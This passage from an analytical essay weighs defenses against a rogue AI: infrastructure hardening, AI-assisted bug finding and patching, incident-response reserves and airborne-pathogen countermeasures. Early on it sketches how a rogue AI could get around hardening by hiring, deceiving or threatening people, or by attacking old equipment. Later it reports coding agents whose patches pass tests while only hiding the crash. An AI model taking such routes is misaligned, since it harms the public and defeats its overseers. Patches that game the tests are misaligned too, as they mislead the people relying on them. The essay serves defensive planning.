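Steffenson is less hopeful about fighting on the attacker's terms. He argues that for three decades defenders caught up with attackers' new methods because the gap stayed small enough to close. In 2018, US forces adopted a doctrine of contesting networks continuously instead of waiting for attacks, which descends directly from Lynn's call to keep maneuvering. Steffenson considers this doctrine necessary but no longer sufficient. He wants a fixed line of defense behind the maneuver, made of valves and relays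 instead of code.

Steffenson's laboratory developed the method he recommends, so he is not a neutral judge of it. Buterin would probably accept most of it anyway, because they are discussing different systems. Buterin describes software that developers can rebuild with the best tools, while Steffenson is concerned with existing plants whose owners have little reason to change them. Internet connections save those owners money every day, and the value of resilience is nearly impossible to show until an attack. Steffenson argues that redesign now compares better with constant monitoring, whose cost is rising, but he gives no numbers.

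### People, suppliers, old equipment and physical access

No attacker, however clever, can violate a property that has been correctly proved, but an attacker can still go around the proof. The Maginot Line mostly held, and the German army bypassed it. The protection therefore depends on what the proof covers, and nearly every kind of hardening leaves four routes around it.

| Route | Why hardening does not close it | What can still be done |
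|---|---|---|
| People | An operator with the right password can give a harmful command | Require several approvals; put physical limits on what any command can do |
| Suppliers | Chips and software may arrive with flaws or with malicious code inside | Check hardware as well as software, and buy critical parts from more than one source |
| Old equipment | It may have no source code, no tests and no room for new software | Disconnect it, or build physical limits around it |
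| Physical access | Somebody can plug in a device or close a valve by hand | Guards, locks and tamper alarms |

To address the supplier problem, Buterin wants manufacturers to design critical hardware so that others can verify it. He cites IRIS, a current hardware verification project, as a starting point.

Physical access is difficult for a rogue AI because it has no body. It would have to hire, deceive or threaten a person, or take over a robot, and an accomplice can get caught or change their mind. Tampering with a factory's output usually takes time too. These routes resemble the Ardennes, the wooded hills that German armies crossed to get past the Maginot Line in 1940. They are passable but slow, so a defender who watches them may get some warning. Routes that rely on people are a partial exception, since an AI can reach thousands of them online at once.

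If old equipment is still connected to a network, an AI can attack it directly from anywhere, at the speed of software, and the same flaw may be exploitable in every copy of a controller. By Bier's logic, an attacker who can see the defenses will attack the old equipment first, so a proof about a new kernel adds little safety while an old controller next to it controls the same pump. The cheapest improvement is often to disconnect the old controller from the network or fit a mechanical limit on the pump.

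Money spent on shared software protects many targets at once, which is also why a common border was the better choice in Powell's model. A safer version of a library that thousands of programs use protects each program once it is updated, but it doesn't help machines that nobody updates.

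## AI-assisted response to cyberattacks

Updating machines is the last step in repairing a software flaw, and usually the slowest. Someone first has to find and confirm the flaw, then write and test a fix. If an attacker got in before the update, someone also has to find and remove them. The people and programs that do these jobs are computer security's mobile reserve. AI has made the early steps much faster but has helped less with the later ones.

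### Sixty-three planted flaws

The largest controlled test of AI on the early steps was the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health research. Seven of the 42 original teams reached the final in August 2025. The organizers planted 63 flaws, mostly modeled on past ones, in 24 open-source projects that hospitals and critical infrastructure rely on, including the network analyzer Wireshark. Each team's system then ran for about 143 hours without human help and could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. According to *SoK*, a study of the competition by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), a correct patch earned up to six points and a proof that a flaw existed earned up to two. Late answers lost up to half their value, and a system that submitted many wrong answers lost part of its score.

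DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, taking 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams found 37 percent of the flaws, patched 25 percent and needed two hours per patch, according to Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. The finalists also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these flaws and 11 patches, while Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws and 12 patches.

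DARPA's figure of about $152 per successful task understates the cost of fixing a flaw. A task could be a proof, a patch, a judgment on somebody else's bug report or a bundle of these. Carney's total of $359,000 for all seven teams implies about 2,360 successes, so the count must include many duplicates. Divided among the 43 planted flaws that at least one team patched, the total comes to about $8,300 each. One good system would cost less, since the seven teams repeated one another's work.

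A patch can also pass every automatic test and still be wrong. Outside the competition, Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to Claude Code, a general-purpose programming agent. It produced patches that passed the tests for 53 of the 63 flaws, but experts rejected 20 of those patches. Some hid the crash without fixing its cause, for example by stopping an endless loop after a fixed number of iterations. Others changed what the program did in ways the tests didn't cover. The two top-scoring competition systems did better, but 16 and 21 percent of their patches were wrong. A third team had no wrong patches, perhaps because it filtered them strictly before submitting.

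The experts needed about one person-week to check Claude Code's patches, or roughly 45 minutes per flaw. A company can run a hundred copies of a patching program at once, but it cannot expand expert review in the same way.

System failures decided much of the ranking. Team Atlanta's score was nearly 80 percent higher than the runner-up's, largely because its system was still working at the end. Two rival systems stalled partway, possibly because Wireshark's test files needed about a terabyte of disk space. Another ran out of memory and never recovered. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system using only standard techniques could have finished in the top three if it had kept running. These failures matter for an automated reserve, which would have to work hardest under the same kind of unusual, heavy load.

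### Reports and repairs

Two company programs have since used AI to find bugs in software in real use. Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 by giving about 50 partner organizations access to Mythos Preview, the model that found the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. By May 22, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in those projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these serious ones and judged 91 percent to be real and 62 percent to be high or critical. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75.

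Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they were already dealing with many poor AI-written bug reports. Anthropic said the bottleneck was the human capacity to check, report and repair flaws. It expected many more patches soon, since by convention maintainers have 90 days before a flaw becomes public.

The 90 days passed, and the recorded number of fixes grew far more slowly than the number of findings.

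| 2026 | Possible flaws found in open-source projects | Fixes on record |
|---|---|---|
| May 22 | 23,019 | 97 |
| Early September | 26,153 | 202 in Anthropic's public ledger, 421 on its dashboard |
| November 9 | 37,966 | 217 in the ledger |

Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted the May count of fixes from that dashboard to a security mailing list. The September figures come from Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, and the November figures from his follow-up, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells information about software flaws. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, brought the gap to a wider audience.

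The 0.6 percent fix rate in the November figures exaggerates the failure, because most findings had never reached a maintainer. By September about 2,300 had, and by the ledger's count maintainers had fixed about 9 percent of those. The ledger is also a poor record, since Anthropic had updated it only twice by then and reported double the number of fixes on its dashboard. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier had already complained that something in the May report's data looked wrong and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details.

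The reports themselves are part of the problem. Among the findings for which Garrity could compare severity ratings, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that way. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, and someone still had to investigate each rejected one.

In Patch the Planet, part of OpenAI's Daybreak program, security researchers funded by OpenAI check the findings, remove duplicates and test patches before a maintainer sees them. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) lists 858 findings in 41 projects, 263 patches and 143 patches that maintainers accepted, so about 17 percent of the findings led to an accepted fix. That rate is much higher than Glasswing's, but the projects had signed up for help, and there were far fewer of them. Help of this kind is scarce. *Daybreak* cites research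 by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that fewer than ten developers had written more than 90 percent of a year's new code in 94 percent of the widely used open-source projects studied.

Organizations that own their code and employ people to maintain it fix flaws much faster. Anthropic says that business customers used its Claude Security tool to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, or about 100 a day. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. OpenAI reports that human reviewers have marked more than 70,000 findings from its Codex Security tool as fixed. It also reports more than 500,000 fixes, but that count deserves less weight because software made it. All these cases used the same kind of AI, so most of the difference in speed probably comes from who has the staff and the authority to change the code.

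### A four-line fix

An accepted patch doesn't protect a computer until it is installed there. In October 2026, Linux developers fixed a flaw in the code that sets up ordinary internet connections. On some servers, the flaw let an attacker take complete control without logging in. The dates below come from Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), except for the release date of Linux 4.4.

- **January 2016.** Linux 4.4 comes out with the flaw in it.
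- **By mid-October 2026.** A researcher at Anthropic has reported the flaw, and Linux developers have released a fix that changes four lines.
- **October 31.** Ubuntu and Red Hat, two of the most widely used versions of Linux, still list their systems as vulnerable and are working on updates.
- **By November 6.** The security researcher Marcus Hutchins has counted about 2.1 million servers that accept the type of connection the attack needs. He has also seen scanning that looks like a search for this flaw. Nobody has reported a mass attack.

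Ubuntu and Red Hat users waited at least two weeks to receive the fix after it became public, and they still had to install it on their servers. During that time, anyone could read the fix and work out what flaw it repaired.

Without waiting for the update, administrators could switch off the optional feature that exposed the flaw and restart the affected services, or add a firewall rule that blocks a type of packet that legitimate traffic rarely uses. Red Hat published such a rule while still preparing the update. A stopgap like this takes a competent administrator minutes, so it is a better example of a fast reserve than the patch. But someone has to know about the flaw and be allowed to change the settings on a working server.

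More of these flaws are being found. In mid-October OpenAI ran an automated search of the Linux kernel with an unreleased model. In ten days it found 2,300 possible flaws, reproduced 1,700 and built 948 working attacks that turn an ordinary user account into full control of the machine. Hackaday puts the cost at about $1,279 per attack, while the hacking contest Pwn2Own has paid $20,000 for one. Other contributors fixed more than 100 kernel flaws of this kind in the same ten days. If each of the 948 attacks uses a different flaw, and fixes continue at ten a day, repairing them all will take about three months.

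The table compares the speed of each step. The figures for writing and installing a fix without AI date from 2025 and come from Semiconductor Engineering's *AIxCC 2025*.

| Step | Mostly by people | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | More than ten years for the Linux flaw | 2,300 possible kernel flaws in ten days |
| Confirm it | 1,752 of 6,202 serious Glasswing findings checked by May 22 | 1,700 kernel flaws reproduced in the same ten days |
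| Write a fix | 6 to 40 hours of work | 45 minutes on average in the DARPA final |
| Test and accept it | About two weeks for a serious open-source flaw, including writing the fix | Automatic tests, which passed 20 wrong patches out of 53 |
| Install it | Median of 35 days for critical flaws in web applications and about 61 on internet-facing machines | The owner still has to do it |

Semiconductor Engineering compares the 45 minutes with the 35 and 61 days, but these measure different things. Competitors did not have to persuade maintainers or update customers. Producing a fix takes two weeks and installing it takes 35 days, so even a perfect fix written instantly would only cut the total from 49 days to 35. In health care, an ARPA-H official put the average time to patch a flaw at 491 days, compared with 60 to 90 in other sectors, as Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* reports.

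According to Semiconductor Engineering, attackers needed about five days on average to start exploiting a flaw. Under the earlier model of random delays, a median of 35 days to install a fix means an average of about 50, and the owner would install it before attacks began only 9 percent of the time. To raise that to 63 percent, owners would have to install fixes within three days on average. These estimates are too pessimistic for most machines today, because the five days end when somebody first uses the flaw anywhere, and most owners are not the first target. A rogue AI that could attack every vulnerable machine at once would remove much of that extra time.

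Some companies are working on the installation step. IBM and Red Hat have fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used Java libraries and adapted each fix to the old versions their customers still run, so customers can install it without upgrading first. Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that customers remain exposed until they apply the fixes, and that everyone else has to wait for a public release. There are also more patches to install. Anthropic reports that a recent release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number. Steffenson expects Glasswing to give defenders more time without changing the underlying contest, and the figures so far support him, at least on installation.

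### Intruders already inside

Patching a flaw does not remove an attacker who has already used it. Responders have to find every stolen password and hidden program, because an intruder who keeps one of them can come back.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests how well AI models can attack cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many steps. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's ranges. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed one of them, the 32-step "The Last Ones", in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. Ten attempts is a small sample, and each company is describing its own model. In their announcements, neither company says whether the networks had active defenders, meaning people or programs that detect and disrupt attacks. The results therefore show that a model can carry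 out a whole attack, but not that it could do so against active defenders. AI agents have also breached real networks, including Hugging Face's in July 2026.

Small differences in the success rate at each step add up over 32 steps. If every step is equally hard and one failure ends the attempt, GPT-5.5's score corresponds to a 95 percent success rate per step and GPT-5.6 Sol's to 99 percent. If defenders could stop the stronger model just 5 percent of the time at each step, it would complete fewer than 14 percent of its attempts. A model that can retry would do better, but each retry gives defenders another chance to notice it. This is a good reason to follow Anthropic's advice to adopt measures that don't depend on any one patch arriving in time, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping full logs.

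Defenders' weak point is noticing intrusions. The security company CrowdStrike found that criminals who broke into a network in 2024 took 48 minutes on average to move from the first machine to another, and 51 seconds in the fastest case. Mandiant, an incident response firm owned by Google, found that the median intruder that year went undetected for 11 days. These figures predate the models above, which would probably move faster than a human criminal.

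In *To defend against malicious AI*, Nouri (2025) proposes closing this gap with a "digital immune system" of AI programs that learn what normal activity looks like on a power grid or hospital network and contain anything unusual before a person notices. Banks already use such programs to flag suspicious payments within milliseconds. Nouri also cites the DARPA challenge as a demonstration, but its systems repaired source code and never had to recognize or expel an intruder. In a closer example from Anthropic, Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after an attacker had taken over a customer's email account. This is a single case, and Anthropic doesn't say how long the detection took.

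A bank can hold a suspicious payment for an hour without much harm, but mistakenly cutting off a hospital's network could hurt patients. An automatic responder in a hospital therefore has to be right much more often than one in a bank before anyone will let it act alone.

### The EU Cybersecurity Reserve

The European Union has a reserve of cyberattack responders called the EU Cybersecurity Reserve. Its legal basis is the Cyber Solidarity Act, Regulation (EU) 2025/38, which came into force in February 2025. Under the act (EUR-Lex), private security companies promise to provide services when a serious incident occurs, and they must show that they have experienced staff and can start work quickly. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, runs the reserve with €36 million from the Digital Europe Programme, according to the European Commission's *ENISA to operate the EU Cybersecurity Reserve* (2025).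 The funding period ends in 2027, though ENISA (2025) says it can be extended.

National cyber crisis authorities and incident response teams request help from the reserve on behalf of organizations in critical sectors, since a company under attack cannot do so itself. CERT-EU, a central team, makes requests for EU institutions. Countries outside the EU can apply if they have joined the Digital Europe Programme on terms that include the reserve. A request has to describe the incident, the help needed and what the victim has already done. EU users must get an answer within 48 hours. If several requests arrive together, officials rank them by criteria such as severity, the importance of the organization and the risk that the incident will cross borders. EU members get priority if requests rank equally.

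Little is public about how the reserve has performed. Pisonero Hernández, in *European Commission calls on EU Council to authorise support for Ukraine*, reported that Moldova was the only country outside the EU to have benefited by May 2026, and that ENISA would not disclose which services had been used or by whom. Ukraine gained access in June, according to the European Commission's *EU provides cyber support to Ukraine against major attacks* (2026). Users must report the results within two months, but only to official bodies, so outsiders cannot judge whether the help arrived in time.

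Forty-eight hours is 60 times as long as 48 minutes. If the reserve took 48 hours on average from breach to action, and harm took five days on average, the model of random delays would give it a 71 percent chance of arriving in time. If harm took one day, the chance would fall to a third. Both chances exceed the 10 percent at which a small reserve becomes worthwhile in the earlier example. But the 48 hours cover only the decision, which comes after the intruder is discovered, and discovery typically took 11 days. ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve* describes the reserve as mainly a service for after an incident. The reserve is better suited to limiting damage and restoring service than to stopping a fast attack.

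### How many attacks at once

ComplexDiscovery's *ENISA to Operate EU Cybersecurity Reserve with €36 Million Budget* doubts that the money would last through a major EU-wide attack. It cites NotPetya, malware that caused an estimated $10 billion of damage in 2017. The reserve's budget is less than half a percent of that, although responding to an attack normally costs much less than the damage it causes.

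For a rough estimate of the reserve's capacity, suppose an expert costs €1,500 a day and a serious incident needs ten experts for 30 days. These figures are invented but plausible for a large organization that has to rebuild its network. The whole budget would then buy 24,000 expert days, enough for 80 incidents. That is about three for each member state over the life of the reserve, or about three a month if they are spread evenly until the end of 2027.

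Attacks would cluster if a single flaw let an AI into thousands of networks on the same day. If one in 10,000 of the 2.1 million servers in the Linux case led to a serious incident, and a fifth of those incidents were in the EU, the EU would face 42 at once. Responding would use just over half the budget but require 420 experts immediately, so the reserve would probably run out of people before money. The security companies' other customers would also be asking for help that day. Contracts that commit staff in advance help, but only up to the number of people specified in them.

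If AI did two thirds of the work on each incident, the same 420 experts could handle 126 incidents instead of 42. Nobody has shown that much labor saving on live intrusions, and an attacker with similar tools could also attack more networks. Temporary fixes help more in a crisis like this, because one tested firewall rule protects every network with the same flaw, and copying it takes no extra experts.

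Security companies in the reserve can convert unused expert days into preparation, such as exercises and training, so the money is not wasted if no major attack comes. But converted days are no longer available to respond to an attack, and ENISA has to decide how many to convert without knowing when the next one will come.

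## Protection against an engineered pathogen

Administrators can copy a firewall rule to any number of networks, but each person needs their own dose of a vaccine or drug. Somebody has to make and deliver those doses while the pathogen keeps spreading without further help from whoever released it.

An engineered pathogen is a virus or bacterium that someone has deliberately built or altered. DNA synthesis screening aims to stop people from making one. If one gets out anyway, the remaining defenses are broad passive protection, such as clean indoor air, and rapid response, which includes surveillance, tests, drugs and vaccines.

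### How clean air slows an epidemic

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people that one case infects. An epidemic grows when R is above 1 and dies out when it is below 1. Most estimates of R for the early COVID-19 virus, before people had immunity or took precautions, are around 3.

Many respiratory viruses spread in tiny particles that infected people breathe out and can float for hours. In an occupied room, the amount of virus in the air levels off once the room loses virus as fast as people release it. If the room loses it twice as fast, people breathe in half as much. Engineers measure the loss in air changes per hour, where one air change is a volume of clean air equal to the volume of the room.

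Suppose leaks give a closed room half an air change an hour, and particles settling and viruses decaying have the same effect as one more air change an hour would. Adding the five air changes an hour that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends raises the total from 1.5 to 6.5 and cuts the amount of virus people inhale by a factor of 4.3.

Ventilation supplies those air changes with outdoor air, and filters supply them by cleaning the air in the room. Germicidal ultraviolet light inactivates viruses in airborne particles without removing the particles. Conventional germicidal lamps can harm skin and eyes, so newer ones use a shorter wavelength called far-UVC, which appears to be much safer. In the laboratory, far-UVC doses of 1.2 and 1.7 millijoules per square centimeter inactivated 99.9 percent of two airborne coronaviruses (Buonanno, Welch and colleagues, 2020, *Far-UVC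 light (222 nm) efficiently and safely inactivates airborne human coronaviruses*). A Danish trial described below worked under an exposure limit of 23 millijoules per square centimeter a day. The lamps can also form ozone and fine particles (Hosseini Narouei, Tang and colleagues, 2025, *Effects of germicidal far-UVC on ozone and particulate matter*), so rooms that use them still need some ventilation.

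A treated room protects people only while they are in it. If treated rooms account for half of all transmission and the treatment prevents 74 percent of infections there, R falls by 37 percent, from 3 to about 1.9. Even a perfect treatment in those rooms would lower R only to 1.5.

### Measurements in schools and care homes

The 74 percent comes from the Marche region of Italy, which paid to install mechanical ventilation in 316 classrooms in 2021. *Increasing ventilation reduces SARS-CoV-2 airborne transmission in schools* (Buonanno, Ricolfi and colleagues, 2022) compared them with 10,125 classrooms that relied on leaks and open windows. Students in the ventilated rooms had a 74 percent lower risk of catching COVID-19 by the most cautious of four measures, and an 80 percent lower risk where the airflow exceeded 10 liters per second per student.

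But schools had to apply for the money, so they may have differed from the others in ways that also lowered infections. The comparison includes only 31 cases in ventilated rooms and leaves out cases that weren't part of a classroom cluster. In one of the four provinces the reduction was 29 percent. The untreated rooms had very poor ventilation, typically under 1 liter per second per student, so a building with decent airflow would gain less from added ventilation.

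Studies of air filters in schools suggest that they reduce illness by a smaller percentage than they reduce airborne particles. *Air Cleaners and Respiratory Infections in Schools* reports that portable filters in two Swiss classes with 38 students cut airborne particles by 77 percent but the estimated risk of infection by only 27 percent, with an uncertainty range from a 56 percent reduction to an 18 percent increase. Students also catch viruses at home and with friends. If the filters prevented 77 percent of classroom infections, a 27 percent overall reduction would mean that about a third of the students' infections happened in class. In a larger randomized trial in 95 Italian classrooms, which *Ventilation and filtration strategies to reduce respiratory infections in schools* cites from a preprint, air purifiers cut pollution by 28 percent and absences by 11 percent.

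Two randomized trials in homes for older people found smaller effects. Hay, Brierley and colleagues (2026), in *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes*, put portable filters in the bedrooms and shared rooms of English care homes. Residents had 8 percent fewer respiratory infections than those in homes without filters, but the result is compatible with anything from a 36 percent reduction to a 33 percent increase. Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues (2025), in *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, switched conventional ultraviolet units on and off in shared areas of four Australian facilities. Infections were 9 percent lower with the units on, but the range ran from 23 percent lower to 9 percent higher. A later analysis of the trend over 110 weeks showed a statistically significant 12 percent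 reduction, but the team had not planned that analysis.

Critics of the English trial think it tested weak equipment. In CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?*, a news report from a University of Minnesota research center, two air quality scientists calculate that the filters supplied only one or two air changes an hour. The researchers counted a home as compliant if its filters were running in at least 20 percent of checks, and staff mostly used the quietest setting. In the example room above, a filter that adds 1.5 air changes an hour would halve the virus in the air, but running it a fifth of the time would cut average exposure by only 10 percent. That is close to the trial's 8 percent, though nobody outside the trial knows how long the filters ran, and the University of Bristol says that compliance was high. Alastair Hay, who led the trial, defends it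 as a test of what filters do in ordinary care homes. A government planning to rely on portable filters needs to know that. Equipment built into a building, which nobody has to switch on, should avoid some of these problems.

The most impressive figure comes from far-UVC lamps, but it is also one of the least reliable. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) compared two Danish care homes fitted with the lamps with ten others. Hospital-treated infections were 88 percent lower in the home with lamps only in its common rooms. They were just 31 percent lower in the home that also had lamps in residents' bedrooms, a difference that could be due to chance. More light should not work less well, so other differences between the homes probably explain much of the result. The team did not assign homes at random, and one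 member works for the lamps' manufacturer. A stricter French trial, *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices*, fitted 848 conventional ultraviolet units in 12 nursing homes and hid filters inside some of them so that nobody could tell which worked. Its last season was due to end in April 2026.

Stockpiled masks are partly a reserve, because they have to be distributed and worn, but like filters they work against unidentified airborne pathogens. Buonanno and Ricolfi's team assumed in its simulations that respirators, which fit tightly, reduce a wearer's risk by up to 80 percent. If everybody wore one in the settings where half of transmission occurs, R would fall by up to 40 percent.

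Combining masks with ventilation in the same places adds little. Together they would prevent about 95 percent of infections there, but half of transmission happens elsewhere, so R would fall by only 47 percent. Further reductions have to come from other places, probably people's homes.

### Noticing a new pathogen

The reserve cannot start work until somebody notices the pathogen. Genetic analyses suggest that the COVID-19 virus began spreading among people between mid-November and early December 2019. Its full genome became public on January 11, 2020, five to eight weeks later. The H5N1 bird flu virus probably spread among American dairy cattle for two to four months before officials confirmed it there in March 2024. HIV spread for about 60 years before doctors recognized AIDS in 1981.

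Doctors usually find a new disease when several patients have the same unexplained symptoms. Routine laboratory tests are little help at that stage because PCR, the most common method, copies only the genetic sequences that the test's designers chose in advance. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads the genetic material of everything in a sample, such as sewage or the dust on an air filter. Analysts can then look for sequences that resemble a known threat, or that are unfamiliar and becoming more common.

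The more sequences a laboratory reads from sewage, the earlier it can detect a new virus. Suppose, using invented numbers, that when 1 percent of a city is infected, one in 10 million sequences in its sewage comes from the virus. A laboratory reading a billion sequences a day would then see about 100 viral sequences daily. It would see ten if 0.1 percent were infected and only one at 0.01 percent, which is too few to raise an alarm. Real numbers vary enormously between pathogens, because some barely appear in sewage. Testing one city's sewage also can't detect an outbreak in another.

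After analysts spot a possible outbreak, a laboratory has to confirm it and officials have to believe it. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) lists limited early detection among the persistent problems that outbreaks in 2025 exposed, and says that systems for activating a response quickly still have not been tested enough.

### A hundred days to a vaccine

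The Secretariat tracks the 100 Days Mission, an international goal that the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), a vaccine funder, set out in 2021 and that the G7 and G20 support. Under this goal, within 100 days of recognizing a pandemic threat, the world should have accurate rapid tests, a first set of treatments with emergency authorization, and an authorized vaccine ready for production at scale. Mass vaccination could therefore begin on day 100, but most people would wait much longer for a dose.

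The wait for a COVID-19 vaccine was 332 days. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley et al., 2022) dates the first vaccination outside a trial to December 8, 2020, and estimates from official death counts that the first year of vaccination prevented 14.4 million deaths. *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (Barnsley, Olivera Mesa et al., 2024) uses a model fitted to excess deaths in 180 countries and territories to estimate the effect of starting 232 days earlier, on April 20, 2020, with the same pace of rollout. In the model, the earlier start would have prevented another 8.33 million deaths by the end of 2021, or 11.01 million with enough doses everywhere and stronger health systems.

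Both numbers assume that countries kept their lockdowns, school closures and other restrictions unchanged. If countries had lifted restrictions sooner as vaccination progressed, the vaccine would still have prevented 5.76 million deaths, about 31 percent fewer than with restrictions unchanged, and countries would together have had 12,600 more days without restrictions. So the benefit of a fast vaccine partly depends on other measures to hold the epidemic back. CEPI helped fund the study, and nobody can test its central assumption that a good vaccine would have existed by day 100.

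The Secretariat says the 100-day target is "not yet achievable in many areas". Funding for research on priority pathogens other than COVID-19 fell by 29 percent in the 2024 fiscal year, not counting two pathogens that the Secretariat had just added to its list. In August 2025 the US agency BARDA canceled 22 projects on mRNA, the technology behind the fastest COVID-19 vaccines. Across all the pathogens the Secretariat tracks, only three vaccine candidates had moved to a later stage of trials since its previous assessment. Funding for platform technologies, which developers can adapt to a new pathogen, did rise by 21 percent in 2024, but the United States, the largest funder, has since cut back. The Secretariat is due to close in March 2027.

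AI has mostly helped with design. The Secretariat credits it with improving the choice of antigen (the part of a pathogen that a vaccine teaches the immune system to recognize) and the search for existing drugs that might work against a new disease. The Secretariat's examples include CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine and VaxSeer, an MIT tool that predicts which flu strains a vaccine should target.

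In 2020, testing Covid-19 vaccines and building up production took much longer than designing them. Moderna settled the sequence of its vaccine two days after the virus's genome became public, so instant design by AI would have saved only two days. Moderna gave a volunteer the first dose in March, but researchers then had to enroll tens of thousands of people and wait for enough of them to catch the disease to show whether the vaccine worked. Moderna could move so fast partly because scientists had spent years studying related coronaviruses. AI might save far more time on a pathogen without that groundwork, and it could also design antibodies, which protect people as soon as they receive them. People would still have to test, make and distribute any vaccine or antibody that AI designed.

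### Ten infections, a six-week delay and a vaccine

A simple example shows how the two mechanisms work together. Suppose an attacker infects ten people, each case infects three others, and each round of infection takes six days. Doctors identify the pathogen after six weeks, roughly as long as COVID-19 took, and a vaccine arrives 100 days after that. The table shows how many people catch the disease in the latest six-day round if passive protection is already in place when the attack begins.

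| Cut in transmission | R | Doubling time | New infections per round at detection (day 42) | New infections per round when the vaccine arrives (day 142) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3.8 days | 22,000 | Epidemic mostly over |
| 9%, as in the Australian trial | 2.7 | 4.1 days | 11,000 | Epidemic mostly over |
| 37%, Marche ventilation covering half of transmission | 1.9 | 6.5 days | 860 | 35 million |
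| 50% | 1.5 | 10.3 days | 170 | 150,000 |
| 75% | 0.75 | Shrinking | About 1 | None |

Without protection, new infections would reach a billion per round at about day 100, so the vaccine would come six weeks too late for most people. Cutting transmission by 9 percent would delay that point by only ten days. If transmission were halved, the epidemic would keep growing, but the great majority of people would still be healthy when the vaccine arrived.

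Fast responses and passive protection can partly replace each other. If the aim is to have fewer than a million new infections per round when vaccination starts, a slower vaccine needs a larger cut in transmission:

| Time from detection to vaccine | Cut in transmission needed |
|---|---|
| 21 days | None |
| 50 days | 29% |
| 100 days | 46% |
| 332 days, as for COVID-19 | 60% |

Nobody expects to vaccinate people within three weeks of finding a new pathogen, so a reserve without passive protection will fail against a disease like this one. Ventilation and respirators in the places where half of transmission occurs would cut transmission by 47 percent. That would allow just enough time for the 100-day vaccine, but not for one that took as long as the first COVID-19 vaccines.

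The example makes detection look too easy when transmission is low, because 170 infections are harder to notice than 22,000. If detection always took 22,000 new infections per round, then with transmission halved, detection would come on day 114, and 19 million people per round would be catching the disease when the vaccine arrived. That is much worse than 150,000, but still far better than a vaccine arriving after the epidemic is over.

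The example also leaves out people's reactions. In a real pandemic, many people would stay at home and governments would impose restrictions, as they did in 2020. Those measures greatly slow an epidemic, but they cost far more than filters, and people tire of them.

### Buterin's tenfold to twentyfold cut

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin argues that defenses of this kind could stop an AI from wiping out humanity with a pathogen. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which an AI releases a dozen diseases that spread silently and then kill almost everyone. Buterin suggests that better air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, instant testing that tells infected people to quarantine by a factor of 3, and a simple boost to the respiratory immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission by a factor of 18, within his estimate of 10 to 20.

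He says that this would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, "even measles". Estimates of R for measles in a population with no immunity usually run from 12 to 18. An 18-fold cut would bring R down to between 0.7 and 1, which just about supports his claim. A tenfold cut, the bottom of his range, would leave R between 1.2 and 1.8, so measles would still spread.

His factor of 4 for air matches the Marche classrooms almost exactly, but he applies a figure for single rooms to a whole population. If ventilation that good covered the rooms where half of transmission happens, R would fall by a factor of 1.6. In the two randomized care-home trials, the factor was about 1.1. A treatment that prevents 80 percent of infections would reach a factor of 4 overall only if the treated rooms accounted for 94 percent of transmission, so they would have to include most people's homes.

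Reducing transmission by a factor of 3 through testing means preventing two thirds of it. If 80 percent of infected people learned they were infected before they could infect anyone, and 80 percent of those isolated completely, transmission would fall by 64 percent, or a factor of 2.8. Buterin's figure is therefore plausible if the technology exists. He describes devices that would detect an infection passively within hours, which are still under development. Current evidence concerns much more modest improvements. CIDRAP's *Point-of-care respiratory virus testing in nursing homes could prevent hospital transfers* covers a randomized trial in 20 Toronto nursing homes, where an on-site testing machine gave staff faster results. Staff there test residents who already have symptoms, and by then some residents have already infected others.

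Buterin offers no measurement for the immune boost, and "naively" is his own word for it.

Multiplying the factors also assumes that every measure reduces all transmission. If a fifth of transmission happened where none of the measures worked, for instance between partners who share a bed, the combined reduction could not exceed a factor of 5. Applying his factor of 18 to the other four fifths would reduce total transmission by a factor of 4.1.

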